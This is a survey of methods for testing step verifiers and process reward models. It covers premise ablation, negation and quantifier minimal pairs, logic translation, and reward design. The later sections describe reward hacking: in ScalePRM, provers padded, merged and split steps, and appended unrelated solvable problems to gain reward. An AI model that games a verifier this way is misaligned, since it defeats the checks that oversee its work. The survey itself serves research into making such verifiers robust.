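These averages combine two very different groups of steps. The three steps with true conclusions have an average drop of 0.09 and a retained share of 100 percent, while the other two have an average drop of 0.72 and a retained share of zero. This imaginary verifier seems to accept a conclusion if it either follows from the premises or is true anyway. A prover could therefore get its steps accepted by writing true sentences and citing any premises.

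### True conclusions and redundant premises

When a step's premises are removed, a verifier has no inference to judge and may reasonably score only whether the conclusion is true. A high score is then appropriate for a well-known fact, such as that copper conducts electricity. Replacing the premises with those of another step makes the test clearer, because the verifier then has an inference to reject. In both tests, the most informative steps are those with conclusions that nobody could believe without the original premises.

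Such steps can use made-up words, as in the glim example, or false premises, as in the magnet example from BaRDa. Made-up words can lower a valid step's score just because they are unfamiliar, so the tester should first check that the verifier accepts the complete step.

The computational linguistics competition SemEval used a similar design in 2026. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the organizers balanced 960 syllogisms across the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. They ranked systems by

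$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1+\ln(1+\text{CE})},$$

where CE, the content effect, measures how much believability influences the answers. A content effect of 1 already divides accuracy by about 1.7. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a high content effect for the small model Qwen 3 4B, but also warns that so sensitive a formula, combined with a small sample, can heavily penalize a system that is accurate and barely biased. For a verifier, it is simpler to report false accepts separately for believable and unbelievable conclusions.

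Redundant premises cause a different problem. If someone adds "Trees have leaves" to the soil step, removing it should not change the score. "A pencil is made of wood" is nearly redundant because readers already know it, so a score of 0.62 without it is reasonable. If either of two premises is enough alone, only removing both should change the score. Redundant premises are common in machine-written steps, so removing premises one at a time shows little about whether the verifier reads them unless someone has marked which ones the conclusion needs.

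### Whether a model that can ignore the premises does so

Classifiers that see only the hypothesis do well on SNLI. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* that models trained on the full examples may still use the premise, although many researchers took the hypothesis-only results as a sign that they don't really use it. Srikanth and Rudinger imagine a person who learns a task from examples that contain giveaway cues. If the teacher hides the relevant context, the person has to rely on the cues, but with the full examples the same person might learn to do the task properly.

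To test this, they took examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly. They rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one example, they changed a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field to one about an ox carrying her through the Sahara, so the correct label for "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" changed from contradiction to entailment. A model that used only the hypothesis would keep giving the old label.

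The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-base, trained on ordinary SNLI, with 50 edited examples for each change of label.

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The word-counting model got only 16 percent of these examples right. RoBERTa was clearly using the premises, and Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong hypothesis-only result is a warning that a model might ignore context but doesn't prove that it does. That seems right, but the first row is less reassuring if the classifier is used as a reward. When an edit removed the entailment, RoBERTa gave the wrong label 24 percent of the time, and some of those errors were probably false accepts.

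A broader follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on only part of the input, depending on the task and the data. The test therefore has to be run on the verifier itself, whatever a hypothesis-only classifier scores on the verifier's training set.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a dataset can also contain an easy shortcut even when every partial-input model fails on it. In their construction, each premise and each hypothesis begins with a code word, and the label can always be read from the two words together but not from either one alone. The nine pairs include A and B for entailment, A and F for contradiction, and A and D for neutral.

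They found a milder version of this in SNLI itself. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1 percent. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6 percent and solved 15 percent of the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and only the word "camera" from the premise, the classifier correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children in SNLI's captions tend to smile at cameras.

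Lexical overlap is a shortcut of the same kind, since measuring it requires both the premises and the conclusion. A large drop in score after removing the premises therefore doesn't rule it out. A verifier that only counted shared words would give every conclusion a low score without the premises, so it would have an excellent drop and a retained share of zero. It would still accept "Planting trees increases soil erosion". Reversing the premises can expose such a verifier.

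*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies models that look for errors in the records of AI agents' work. It moves one cue within a record while leaving the error where it was, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue. The equivalent test for a step verifier is to change the overlap or the wording without changing whether the step is valid.

### Attestation bias

Large language models may also ignore premises because of what McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) call attestation bias: a model is more likely to classify a hypothesis as entailed if its training text probably contained it. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, they tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, all long since superseded.

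They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, and counted it as attested if the answer was "true". Then they replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one that could apply to the same kinds of people or things. For example, with the hypothesis that George Bush is a politician from Texas, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas". Almost none of the new premises entail their hypotheses, so nearly every "entailment" answer is a false accept.

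With random premises, the models answered "entailment" about twice as often when they considered the hypothesis attested (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). McKenna and colleagues checked the random premises by hand and found that 9.6 percent entailed the hypothesis by accident. Anyone who swaps premises should expect some accidental entailments and measure how often they occur.

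Names seem to trigger recall of memorized information. Replacing the people and things in valid pairs with others of the same type shouldn't change the answers, but GPT-3.5 recognized 92.3 percent of the entailments with the original names, 66.5 percent with obscure replacements, and 55.3 percent with famous ones. With placeholders such as "location X", it recognized 75.7 percent. Telling the models to ignore memorized information made little difference.

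The bias also inflated ordinary test scores. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where attestation pointed to the right label and 10.8 on pairs where it pointed to the wrong one. LLaMA fell from 65.5 to 8.1 and PaLM from 79.1 to 31.5. These models would therefore have readily accepted steps from a prover that writes well-known facts.

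### Newer models

Later studies suggest the bias has persisted, though its size depends heavily on the task. In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) treat it as a continuing cause of errors and fine-tune models on counterfactual inferences to reduce it. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did better on syllogisms when the logically correct answer was also the intuitive one.

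*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studied language models that grade answers against a reference answer. When the researchers swapped in a different reference, the graders often still relied on their own knowledge. This problem nearly vanished when the new reference agreed with that knowledge, so the graders could follow the procedure when the two didn't conflict.

De Paiva and colleagues found almost no sign of the problem. They replaced the premise in each of 279 pairs from research-level mathematics with "Right adjoints preserve limits", and four language models correctly labeled 96 to 100 percent of the hypotheses neutral. But many of these hypotheses describe what a particular paper does, such as which notions it introduces, so a model is unlikely to have memorized them. The replacement premise was also the same each time and often plainly off topic.

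Pavlíček and colleagues tested two more recent models, Qwen 3.5 with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on real-world claims. The models could answer that a claim was supported, refuted or conflicting, or that there wasn't enough information. With the proper evidence, the two models decided on 203 and 146 of 300 claims. With only evidence written for other claims, they still decided on 7 to 14 percent, whether working alone or in a procedure with several roles. Some of these decisions may not be errors, because some of the replacement evidence may have been relevant by chance.

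*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the protocol above. Verifiers label a claim and cite the sentences that justify the label. The researchers then delete those sentences and ask again, repeating this for four rounds. A verifier that depends on the evidence should soon stop reaching a verdict. The table gives results on FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia.

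| Verifier | Accuracy with all the evidence (%) | Share of that accuracy left after one deletion (%) | After four deletions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 45 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 25 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 56 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2 | 89 | 89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with evidence removed | 95.7 | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made Llama much more accurate, but its predictions barely depended on the evidence. This is partly because Deng and colleagues left out claims labeled "not enough information", so the fine-tuned model was never trained to give that answer. Training a verifier only on complete steps could cause the same problem. The results after one deletion are also hard to interpret, because the remaining text may still contain good evidence.

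The model in the last row was trained on each claim twice, once with its evidence and once without, and the correct answer without evidence was "not enough information." The effect also appeared on three other datasets, where the model kept at most 8 percent of its accuracy after the first deletion. On claims about climate, however, this training gave lower accuracy with full evidence than ordinary fine-tuning did, 74.9 percent compared with 84.5.

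### Mathematical reward models without the question

A process reward model (PRM) scores the steps of a solution, usually in mathematics, and an outcome reward model scores the whole solution. The problem statement serves as the premises. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) altered the input to four such models and measured the change in scores. They removed the question, paired each solution with the wrong question, or replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. They also removed the first half of the solution, the last half, or everything except the final answer.

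With Skywork, a small PRM, removing the question changed the scores least. Pairing the solution with the wrong question usually changed them more, and replacing the numbers changed them most, especially on grade-school problems. Removing everything but the final answer also had a large effect. Xu and colleagues present these changes only as density plots, but they give numerical results for best-of-n selection. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four datasets. Two averages in the paper don't match its own dataset scores, so the table gives recalculated values for those two.

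| Reward model | No selection | Normal input | Question removed | Wrong question | First half removed | Last half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B (best of 16) | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B (best of 16) | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 | 66.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama outcome model, 8B (best of 8) | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama PRM, 8B (best of 8) | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 30.8 | 29.7 |

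Without the question, the larger Skywork model kept 2.8 of the 3.0 points it had gained from selection. The Llama models lost more but kept over 70 percent of their gains. With the wrong question, three of the four models gained nothing or did worse than with no selection.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is internally consistent rather than whether it correctly answers the question. The claim about consistency fits the results well. A solution usually repeats the important facts from its question, so a model can find many errors without seeing the question.

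The second part is less convincing. A solution to one problem is wrong for another, and usually wrong once the numbers change, so a good verifier's scores should change a lot in both cases. With the wrong question, every candidate deserves a low score, so the verifier has little basis for choosing between them. The models evidently used the question when they had one, but it is more worrying that they remained confident without it.

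Consistency is also too weak a standard for a step verifier. A verifier that checked only for contradictions would accept "Planting trees raises house prices" in the soil example, along with any other statement that didn't contradict the premises.

### Testing an entailment-tree verifier

Nobody seems to have published a premise ablation of this kind for a verifier of entailment trees, and the fact-checking experiments are only a rough substitute. Most of the materials exist, since EntailmentBank supplies valid steps and BaRDa supplies valid steps with false premises. The test would still need labels for which premises each conclusion needs, versions of the steps with made-up terms, and a human check of every altered step for accidental entailments.

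The alterations should also differ from those in the verifier's training data. NLProofS trained its verifier on steps with deleted premises and steps with BM25 distractors, so it would probably do well on the same changes, much as Deng and colleagues' retrained model did. Reversed premises would be a fairer test. The sample should also include the prover's own steps, the threshold should be fixed beforehand, and results should be reported separately for true and false conclusions. About 200 accepted steps in each group would be enough to estimate a retained share of 20 percent to within 6 percentage points.

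## Testing negation, quantifiers and monotonicity

The validity of a deductive step often depends on short words such as "some", "all" and "not". "Some of the trees on the hill are oaks" and "All oaks have deep roots" together imply that some of the trees on the hill have deep roots. Changing "some" to "all" in the conclusion makes the step invalid, because the other trees may have shallow roots. Inserting "not" before "oaks" in the first premise of the original step also makes it invalid. In all three versions, every word of the conclusion occurs in the premises, so lexical overlap is 100 percent whether or not the step is valid.

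### Upward and downward monotonicity

Many reasoning steps replace a word with a more general or more specific one, and the surrounding words determine whether the replacement is valid. A position in a sentence is upward monotone if putting a more general word there always gives a sentence that follows from the original. It is downward monotone if putting a more specific word there always does. The position after "some" is upward monotone, so "Some dogs bark" entails "Some animals bark". The position after "no" is downward monotone, so "No animals bark" entails "No dogs bark".

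Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, list the directions for common quantifiers, some of which appear here.

| Quantifier | Noun after it | Rest of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| some, a few, several | Upward | Upward |
| every, all | Downward | Upward |
| no, few, at most five | Downward | Downward |
| most | Neither | Upward |
| exactly five | Neither | Neither |

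"Every tree has deep roots" entails both "Every oak has deep roots" and "Every tree has roots". The noun after "every" is in a downward position, where a more specific term can replace it, and the predicate is in an upward position, where a more general term can. Words such as "not", "without" and "rarely" also create downward positions, as does "if" in the clause it introduces. Two downward contexts cancel out, so "Not every oak has deep roots" entails "Not every tree has deep roots".

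### The older diagnostic sets

FraCaS, a hand-made set from 1994, covers many linguistic topics in 346 problems, but only 37 of them test monotonicity. Yanaka and colleagues built a larger set, MED, with 5,382 pairs. For most of these, crowdworkers made one phrase in a sentence more specific, and a rule determined whether the new sentence followed. Three more workers then judged each pair. Yanaka and colleagues kept only the 22 percent of pairs for which all three judgments matched the rule's result. They added 1,314 problems from linguistics publications and earlier test sets.

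BERT trained on MultiNLI got 82.7 percent of the upward pairs right but only 22.8 percent of the downward pairs, which is worse than random guessing between the two possible answers. It seems to have treated most positions as upward. Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences in MultiNLI's whole training set, so BERT had little chance to learn the difference. BERT also gave the same answers when Yanaka and colleagues replaced "few" with "a few".

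Adding 36,000 generated examples raised accuracy on downward pairs to 70.3 percent but lowered it on upward pairs to 76.0 percent. Accuracy on downward pairs with conditionals rose only from 15.8 to 20.0 percent. This is a concern for a step verifier because so many premises are rules with "if".

Negation is also poorly represented in the training data. *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation* (Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2020) found negation in 1.2 percent of SNLI's sentences, compared with 9 to 30 percent in general English text. MultiNLI was within that range, at 22.6 percent. But in samples of 100 pairs with negation from each dataset, a reader could ignore the negation and still choose the right label about half the time.

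One benchmark makes negation matter by adding "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both in 1,500 existing pairs, which gives 4,500 new pairs. People had to label these by hand because the old label doesn't determine the new ones. For example, "Two people are working on computers" entails "Two people are near the computers" in SNLI. Negating only the premise makes the label neutral, and negating only the hypothesis makes it a contradiction. Models trained on the original datasets did poorly on the new pairs, and further training on the new MultiNLI pairs did not fix the problem.

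A classifier also has to work out a negation's scope, which is the part of the sentence it applies to. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) tests this with 1,202 groups of six examples. "The cowboy did not fall off a horse" entails that he did not fall off a racehorse. "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse" also contains "not", but it doesn't entail the same sentence with "racehorse", because the negation applies to the fear and not to the fall.

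The table shows how well a DeBERTa classifier performed after training on ordinary NLI data plus various additions. MoNLI is a smaller set of word replacements with at most one negation.

| Added training data | No negation (%) | One negation that affects the label (%) | Two that cancel out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 5.0 | 91.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues' pairs | 91.3 | 37.0 | 70.4 |
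| MED | 84.8 | 99.5 | 58.9 |
| MoNLI | 96.2 | 100.0 | 8.9 |
| MoNLI and ScoNe | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Without extra training data, the classifier answered almost as if the negations were absent. Training on MoNLI fixed this but introduced a different error, apparently because the classifier learned to reverse its answer whenever a negation applied, without checking whether a second one cancelled the first. A verifier retrained to fix one weakness therefore also needs testing on related patterns. Even the perfect scores in the last row came from test sentences that used new vocabulary but the same six patterns as the training data.

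Quantifiers such as "most" and "less than half" were harder still. In *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks*, Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard (2022) wrote 100 difficult pairs and varied their wording to make a test with 30 premises and 300 hypotheses. The best model they tested scored 48 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. They picked pairs that were difficult for RoBERTa, so the scores don't measure how often quantifiers cause errors in ordinary text. But other kinds of model failed too, and one DeBERTa model changed a correct answer when the colors of some children's clothes changed from red and green to beige and cyan.

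### Newer models

Early prompted models made the same mistakes. She et al. found that the best prompt for a version of InstructGPT scored 82 percent on ScoNe overall, compared with the 66 percent that a system ignoring every negation would score. Accuracy was 69 percent when a single negation affected the label, and below 50 percent when the sentence also contained an irrelevant negation.

Later evidence from different tests suggests that the strongest models no longer have this basic weakness. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested reasoning with general statements that allow exceptions, like the one about tree roots and soil erosion. Models that scored above 90 percent overall mostly handled negation well and had no systematic trouble with arguments that had more than three premises. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4o, which did no better than chance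 on some patterns with negation when given no examples. Results for weaker models varied widely.

Sensitivity to wording has lasted longer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether a question expressed the same negation with a prefix or with "not". It also cites a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77 percent of the time under simple negation.

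The best current models would probably solve nearly all of MED and ScoNe, but a small classifier trained on MultiNLI may still have all the old weaknesses.

### Making minimal pairs from proof steps

A minimal pair consists of two steps that differ by a word or two but need opposite verdicts. Building pairs from the prover's own steps tests the verifier on the subject matter it will have to judge:

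1. Choose valid steps and make their quantifiers explicit, because it is unclear whether "oaks have deep roots" means all oaks or most.
2. Change one small word, or move it, and leave the other words alone as far as grammar allows.
3. Have two people label both versions without seeing the verifier's scores.
4. Repeat each pair with different nouns, including made-up ones such as "glim" and "dorv".
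5. Count a pair as passed only if the verifier accepts the valid step and rejects the invalid one.

A language model can do much of the editing if people check the results. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) negates items from existing benchmarks in a similar way and validates the results using automatic checks, language models and people.

Here are six pairs from the tree-planting example. "The soil premises" are again the two about tree roots and planting trees.

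| What the pair tests | Valid step | Invalid step |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The soil premises → Planting trees decreases soil erosion | The soil premises → Planting trees does not decrease soil erosion |
| "Some" and "all" | Some of the trees on the hill are oaks + All oaks have deep roots → Some of the trees on the hill have deep roots | The same premises → All of the trees on the hill have deep roots |
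| Moving to a general word | Some oaks prevent erosion + Oaks are trees → Some trees prevent erosion | No oaks prevent erosion + Oaks are trees → No trees prevent erosion |
| Moving to a specific word | No trees cause erosion + Oaks are trees → No oaks cause erosion | Some trees cause erosion + Oaks are trees → Some oaks cause erosion |
| Scope of "not" | All trees reduce erosion + The plant by the stream, which is not old, is a tree → The plant by the stream reduces erosion | All trees reduce erosion + The plant by the stream, which is old, is not a tree → The plant by the stream reduces erosion |
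| "Most" and "some" | Most trees on the hill are old + Most trees on the hill are oaks → Some oaks on the hill are old | Some trees on the hill are old + Most trees on the hill are oaks → Some oaks on the hill are old |

The valid steps should get the label entailment. Among the invalid ones, the negation example is a contradiction and the rest are neutral. The conclusion of the valid "most" step follows because two groups that each include more than half of the trees must overlap.

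Scoring by pairs exposes simple shortcuts. A verifier that treated every position as upward monotone would accept both steps about preventing erosion and reject both steps about causing it. It would get half of the individual steps right but neither pair. The test should also include some edits that don't change the verdict, such as a double negation. Otherwise, a verifier could do well by rejecting every step with an added "not".

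### Translating the step into logic

Another option is to avoid the classifier's judgment by translating the step into first-order logic, a formal language with exact symbols for "all", "some" and "not". The valid step about oaks becomes

$$\exists x\,(\mathrm{HillTree}(x)\wedge \mathrm{Oak}(x)),\quad \forall x\,(\mathrm{Oak}(x)\to \mathrm{DeepRoots}(x))\ \models\ \exists x\,(\mathrm{HillTree}(x)\wedge \mathrm{DeepRoots}(x)),$$

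where ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every" and ⊨ means "entails". A program called a solver adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and checks whether all the statements can be true together. If they can't, the conclusion follows. The solver should also check the premises alone, since contradictory premises entail everything and would let a prover pass any conclusion.

A solver can't be misled by shared words, but someone or something has to write the formulas. In *VeriCoT*, a language model does this for each step of a written argument:

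1. The model translates the step, reusing names from earlier formulas where possible. If several attempts fail, the step is "untranslatable".
2. The solver checks whether the earlier statements contradict the new formula. If they do, the step is a "contradiction".
3. The solver checks whether the earlier statements entail the formula. If they do, the step passes.
4. Otherwise, the model suggests missing premises from the question, the source document or common sense. The solver discards any that conflict with earlier statements, then tries again. If the step still doesn't follow, it is "ungrounded".
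5. A language model can then judge whether the added premises are acceptable.

In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the next step is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow without a rule connecting birth years to ages. The model supplies the rule that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step passes. The paper is wrong that "at most 15" would contradict this rule, because someone who is at most 18 may also be at most 15. The solver would find the claim consistent but unsupported, so the correct verdict is "ungrounded".

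A verifier that adds premises checks whether some acceptable premise would make the conclusion follow, rather than whether it already follows. The verdict then depends heavily on the language model that judges those premises. But on ProofWriter, a set of synthetic logic problems, *VeriCoT* passed only 3.3 percent of arguments without added premises, compared with 45.2 percent with them. Of those that passed with added premises, 94.1 percent had the right final answer, compared with 75.8 percent of all arguments. This is useful evidence about answers, but it doesn't measure how many individual steps were valid.

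Ordinary science steps are much harder to translate. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* tested translators on steps from EntailmentBank without adding premises. Only 2.9 percent of the conclusions were still provable after GPT-4o translated the sentences, and the best specially trained translator reached 7.4 percent. One reason is that the translators often gave the same idea different names in different sentences, and the solver treats those names as unrelated. Many of the steps also rely on everyday knowledge that the premises leave out. Trying 16 translations of every sentence and accepting any combination that worked raised the best result to 32.8 percent. The test contained only valid steps, though, and a verifier that used this method might also accept more invalid ones.

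### When a check fails because of the translation

A failed check doesn't always mean that the reasoning was wrong. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* used a language model to translate the conclusions of 1,305 steps from human-written proofs, then checked the steps with a solver. The solver found that 230 of them did not follow from the premises they cited.

| Cause of the failure | Steps |
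|---|---|
| The conclusion followed from the full set of premises, but not from those cited | 191 |
| The person reasoned badly | 21 |
| The language model mistranslated the conclusion | 11 |
| The dataset's own formula for a premise was wrong | 7 |

A verifier is right to reject the 191 steps with inadequate citations. Of the 39 steps that still failed with all the premises available, 18 failed because of the formulas. The true share of translation errors is probably larger, since the study had already excluded 354 of 763 problems for having formulas that the solver could read but that didn't support the labeled answer.

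In one of the human errors, a premise denied that a song was both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century, and the writer concluded that the song was not from the 12th century. That doesn't follow, because the premise rules out only the combination, and a solver is good at catching this kind of mistake. In one of the translation errors, the step was to conclude that "Wildfeed is a program" from the premise that Wildfeed exists as an unannounced program. The premise's formula treated "Wildfeed" as a property, but the language model treated it as the name of an individual, so the solver rejected a valid step.

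Mistranslations can also affect steps that pass. In a sample of 50 such steps, 46 translations were faithful, three added content to the original sentence, and one changed its meaning. If the score were used as a reward, a prover could learn to write sentences that the translator tends to mistranslate in the prover's favor.

### What VeryTrace leaves to a language model

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible format that doesn't require every sentence to become a logical formula. A language model extracts the facts from the problem before it sees the argument, so that it can't leave out a constraint to suit the argument. The model then translates the argument, and ordinary code checks arithmetic, the order in which steps depend on each other, and any constraints that the model can write as code. The model still judges the assumptions, the deductions and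 whether the final conclusion follows.

How much the code can check depends on the subject. It handled 80.7 percent of the calculation checks on competition mathematics but only 2.8 percent on stories about family relationships. For constraint checks, the figures were 10.8 and 0.8 percent. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the complete verifier accepted 9.7 percent of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4 percent of the correct ones.

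The step about trees and soil involves no calculation. Zhong and colleagues' system would use a language model to check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, which is the same task an entailment classifier performs.

The six minimal pairs are therefore worth running on these systems too. The pair with "most" is especially hard for a translator, because first-order logic can't define that word. If the translator writes "all" instead, the solver accepts the invalid step, because when every tree on the hill is an oak, any old tree there is an old oak. It also rejects the valid step, because the two "all" statements don't guarantee that the hill has any trees.

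## Catching trivial, redundant and over-small steps

A verifier that judged entailment perfectly would still pass useless steps. The simplest kind is a copied premise, which passes because every sentence entails itself. The table shows four other kinds. "The soil premises" are again the two about tree roots and planting trees.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Copied premise | The soil premises → Tree roots reduce soil erosion |
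| Paraphrase | The soil premises → Where trees have roots, less soil erodes |
| Weakened claim | The soil premises → Some tree roots reduce soil erosion |
| Needless split | The soil premises → Planting trees adds trees. A second step then concludes that planting trees adds roots, and a third that the added roots reduce erosion |
| Padded premise list | The soil premises + Trees have leaves + Oaks are trees → Planting trees decreases soil erosion |

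Testing for entailment can't rule out trivial, redundant or over-small steps, because they can all be logically valid. Adding premises never makes a valid step invalid, and splitting a valid step into smaller valid ones keeps the argument valid. Merging steps does too. If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C, so a perfect entailment classifier would accept a whole proof written as a single step. The right size for a step depends on what a reader can follow, which entailment doesn't measure.

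Provers produced useless steps before anyone trained them against a verifier. The copying that Yang and colleagues noticed came from EntailmentWriter, a proof generator from 2021. Dalvi and colleagues, who developed it, sampled 100 steps from its imperfect proofs and found that 41 percent of the faulty ones repeated an input sentence. They suspect the model learned to do this from training proofs whose conclusions share many words with their premises.

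### Whether step scorers notice redundancy

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests whether process reward models (PRMs) can detect nine kinds of problem in mathematics solutions. For most kinds, GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions to include the fault. This produced 758 solutions with redundant steps and another 758 with circular reasoning. The score combines performance on good and faulty steps, and guessing gets 50.

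Fourteen open PRMs averaged 50.5 on redundancy and 52.9 on circular reasoning, while people scored 80.2 and 81.7. The PRMs did better on steps that contradict known facts, averaging 61.5. Model size made little difference to the redundancy score, as a PRM with 72 billion parameters scored 50.4 and its 7-billion version scored 49.0.

A redundant step is still correct, so it's partly understandable that a process reward model (PRM) trained to find mistakes passes it. But the result means that a scorer trained on correctness probably won't discourage padding. Developers still report these scores, as in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026).

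Ranking tests can miss such weaknesses. When Song and colleagues used seven PRMs to pick the best of eight solutions, the PRMs' success was almost uncorrelated (−0.05) with their overall benchmark scores.

### How the scoring rule sets the incentive

How much a prover gains by adding useless steps depends on how the step scores are combined into a reward. If the reward is the mean score, and the verifier gives valid steps 1 and invalid steps 0, a four-step proof with one invalid step earns 0.75. Adding eight trivial steps raises the reward to 11/12, or about 0.92, although the invalid step is still there.

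| Rule | Four steps, one invalid | With eight trivial steps added | Behavior it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 11 | Writing as many easy steps as possible |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.92 | Diluting a bad step with easy ones |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | Splitting the weakest step |
| Product | 0 | 0 | Merging steps or leaving them out |

The product also penalizes length when every step is valid. At 0.98 per step, it is 0.92 for four steps and 0.78 for twelve.

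Padding a chain with trivial steps doesn't change its minimum step score, but splitting a hard step into smaller ones can raise it. If a verifier gives 0.70 to a hard step and 0.95 to each of three smaller steps that could replace it, splitting raises the minimum from 0.70 to 0.95. Even the product of the scores rises, from 0.70 to 0.86. Splitting is an improvement if the smaller steps spell out a real argument.

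But splitting a step can also hide an error. A verifier should reject the step from "Some trees prevent erosion" to "All trees prevent erosion". But it might give a score of 0.8 to each of three smaller steps, from "some" to "many", from "many" to "most" and from "most" to "all". The whole chain would score 0.8 if we take the minimum of the step scores, or 0.51 if we multiply them.

### Splitting and merging in ScalePRM

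In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) saw provers split steps under some rewards and merge them under others. Their best verifier, a 14-billion-parameter language model, writes an explanation and a verdict for each step of a mathematics solution, then a final yes or no for the whole solution. They trained it without an answer key. A larger model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became that step's label.

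The prover was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and training favored those that scored above the group's average. One reward combined the share of accepted steps with the final verdict. If the verifier accepted $k$ of $n$ steps and gave a final verdict $y$ of 0 or 1, the reward was

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y.$$

The prover responded by writing more steps. At training step 80 it solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps, and at training step 270 in 39. One step in the later solution is just the statement that a number written in base *b* is a number in base *b*. Both solutions reach the right answer, so checking answers would not have revealed the padding. The longer one also wrongly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16, a mistake absent from the shorter one. One rejected step lowers the reward by about 0.01 in a 39-step solution, half as much as in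 a 19-step solution.

Padding can add at most 0.4 to this reward, but even a tiny gain can have a large effect on training when all 16 solutions in a group get the same verdict. Their rewards then differ only by the share of accepted steps, and training divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread within the group. This reward led to the lowest test accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues tried.

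Another reward had the opposite effect and led the prover to put its entire solution into one step when no penalty prevented it. In a solution with $K$ steps, each accepted step earned $1/K$ and each rejected step lost $1/K$. These step rewards made up a fifth of the training signal.

The formula gives a fully correct solution a total of 1 however many steps it has, but training favors solutions with fewer steps because it also subtracts the average step reward once for every step. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step solution ends up with 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0, and a one-step solution with 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The verifier also tended to judge the merged step by its first part, which it usually accepted.

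A third method raised the probability of only the accepted steps in successful solutions and lowered the probability of only the rejected steps in failed ones. It had the highest average accuracy on three benchmarks, at 44.0 percent. Without a step penalty, however, it made solutions even longer than the first reward did. The verifier missed errors in very long solutions and rejected few steps, so selecting steps by its verdicts had little effect.

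A prover trained with the simplest reward, which used only the final verdict, scored 41.1 percent on the same three benchmarks. On a wider set of six, it scored 47.4 percent, compared with 43.9 percent for a prover trained on checked answers. The reward worked only with format checks that required exactly one answer and nothing after it. Without them, the prover learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve, and test accuracy fell almost to zero. In one case, it got a question about walking speed wrong, then multiplied a small matrix correctly and received full reward.

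The gain over checked answers may not carry over to an entailment classifier, which gives no explanations. A version of the verifier without explanations averaged 44.1 percent, about the same as checked answers. The verifier was also twice the size of the prover, whereas a small classifier would have to judge a stronger model.

### Adding up step rewards or taking the lowest

Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that step onward. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, identify this convention as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Their method, PURE, instead uses the lowest reward. If $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$ and $w$ is the position of the worst of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

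$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

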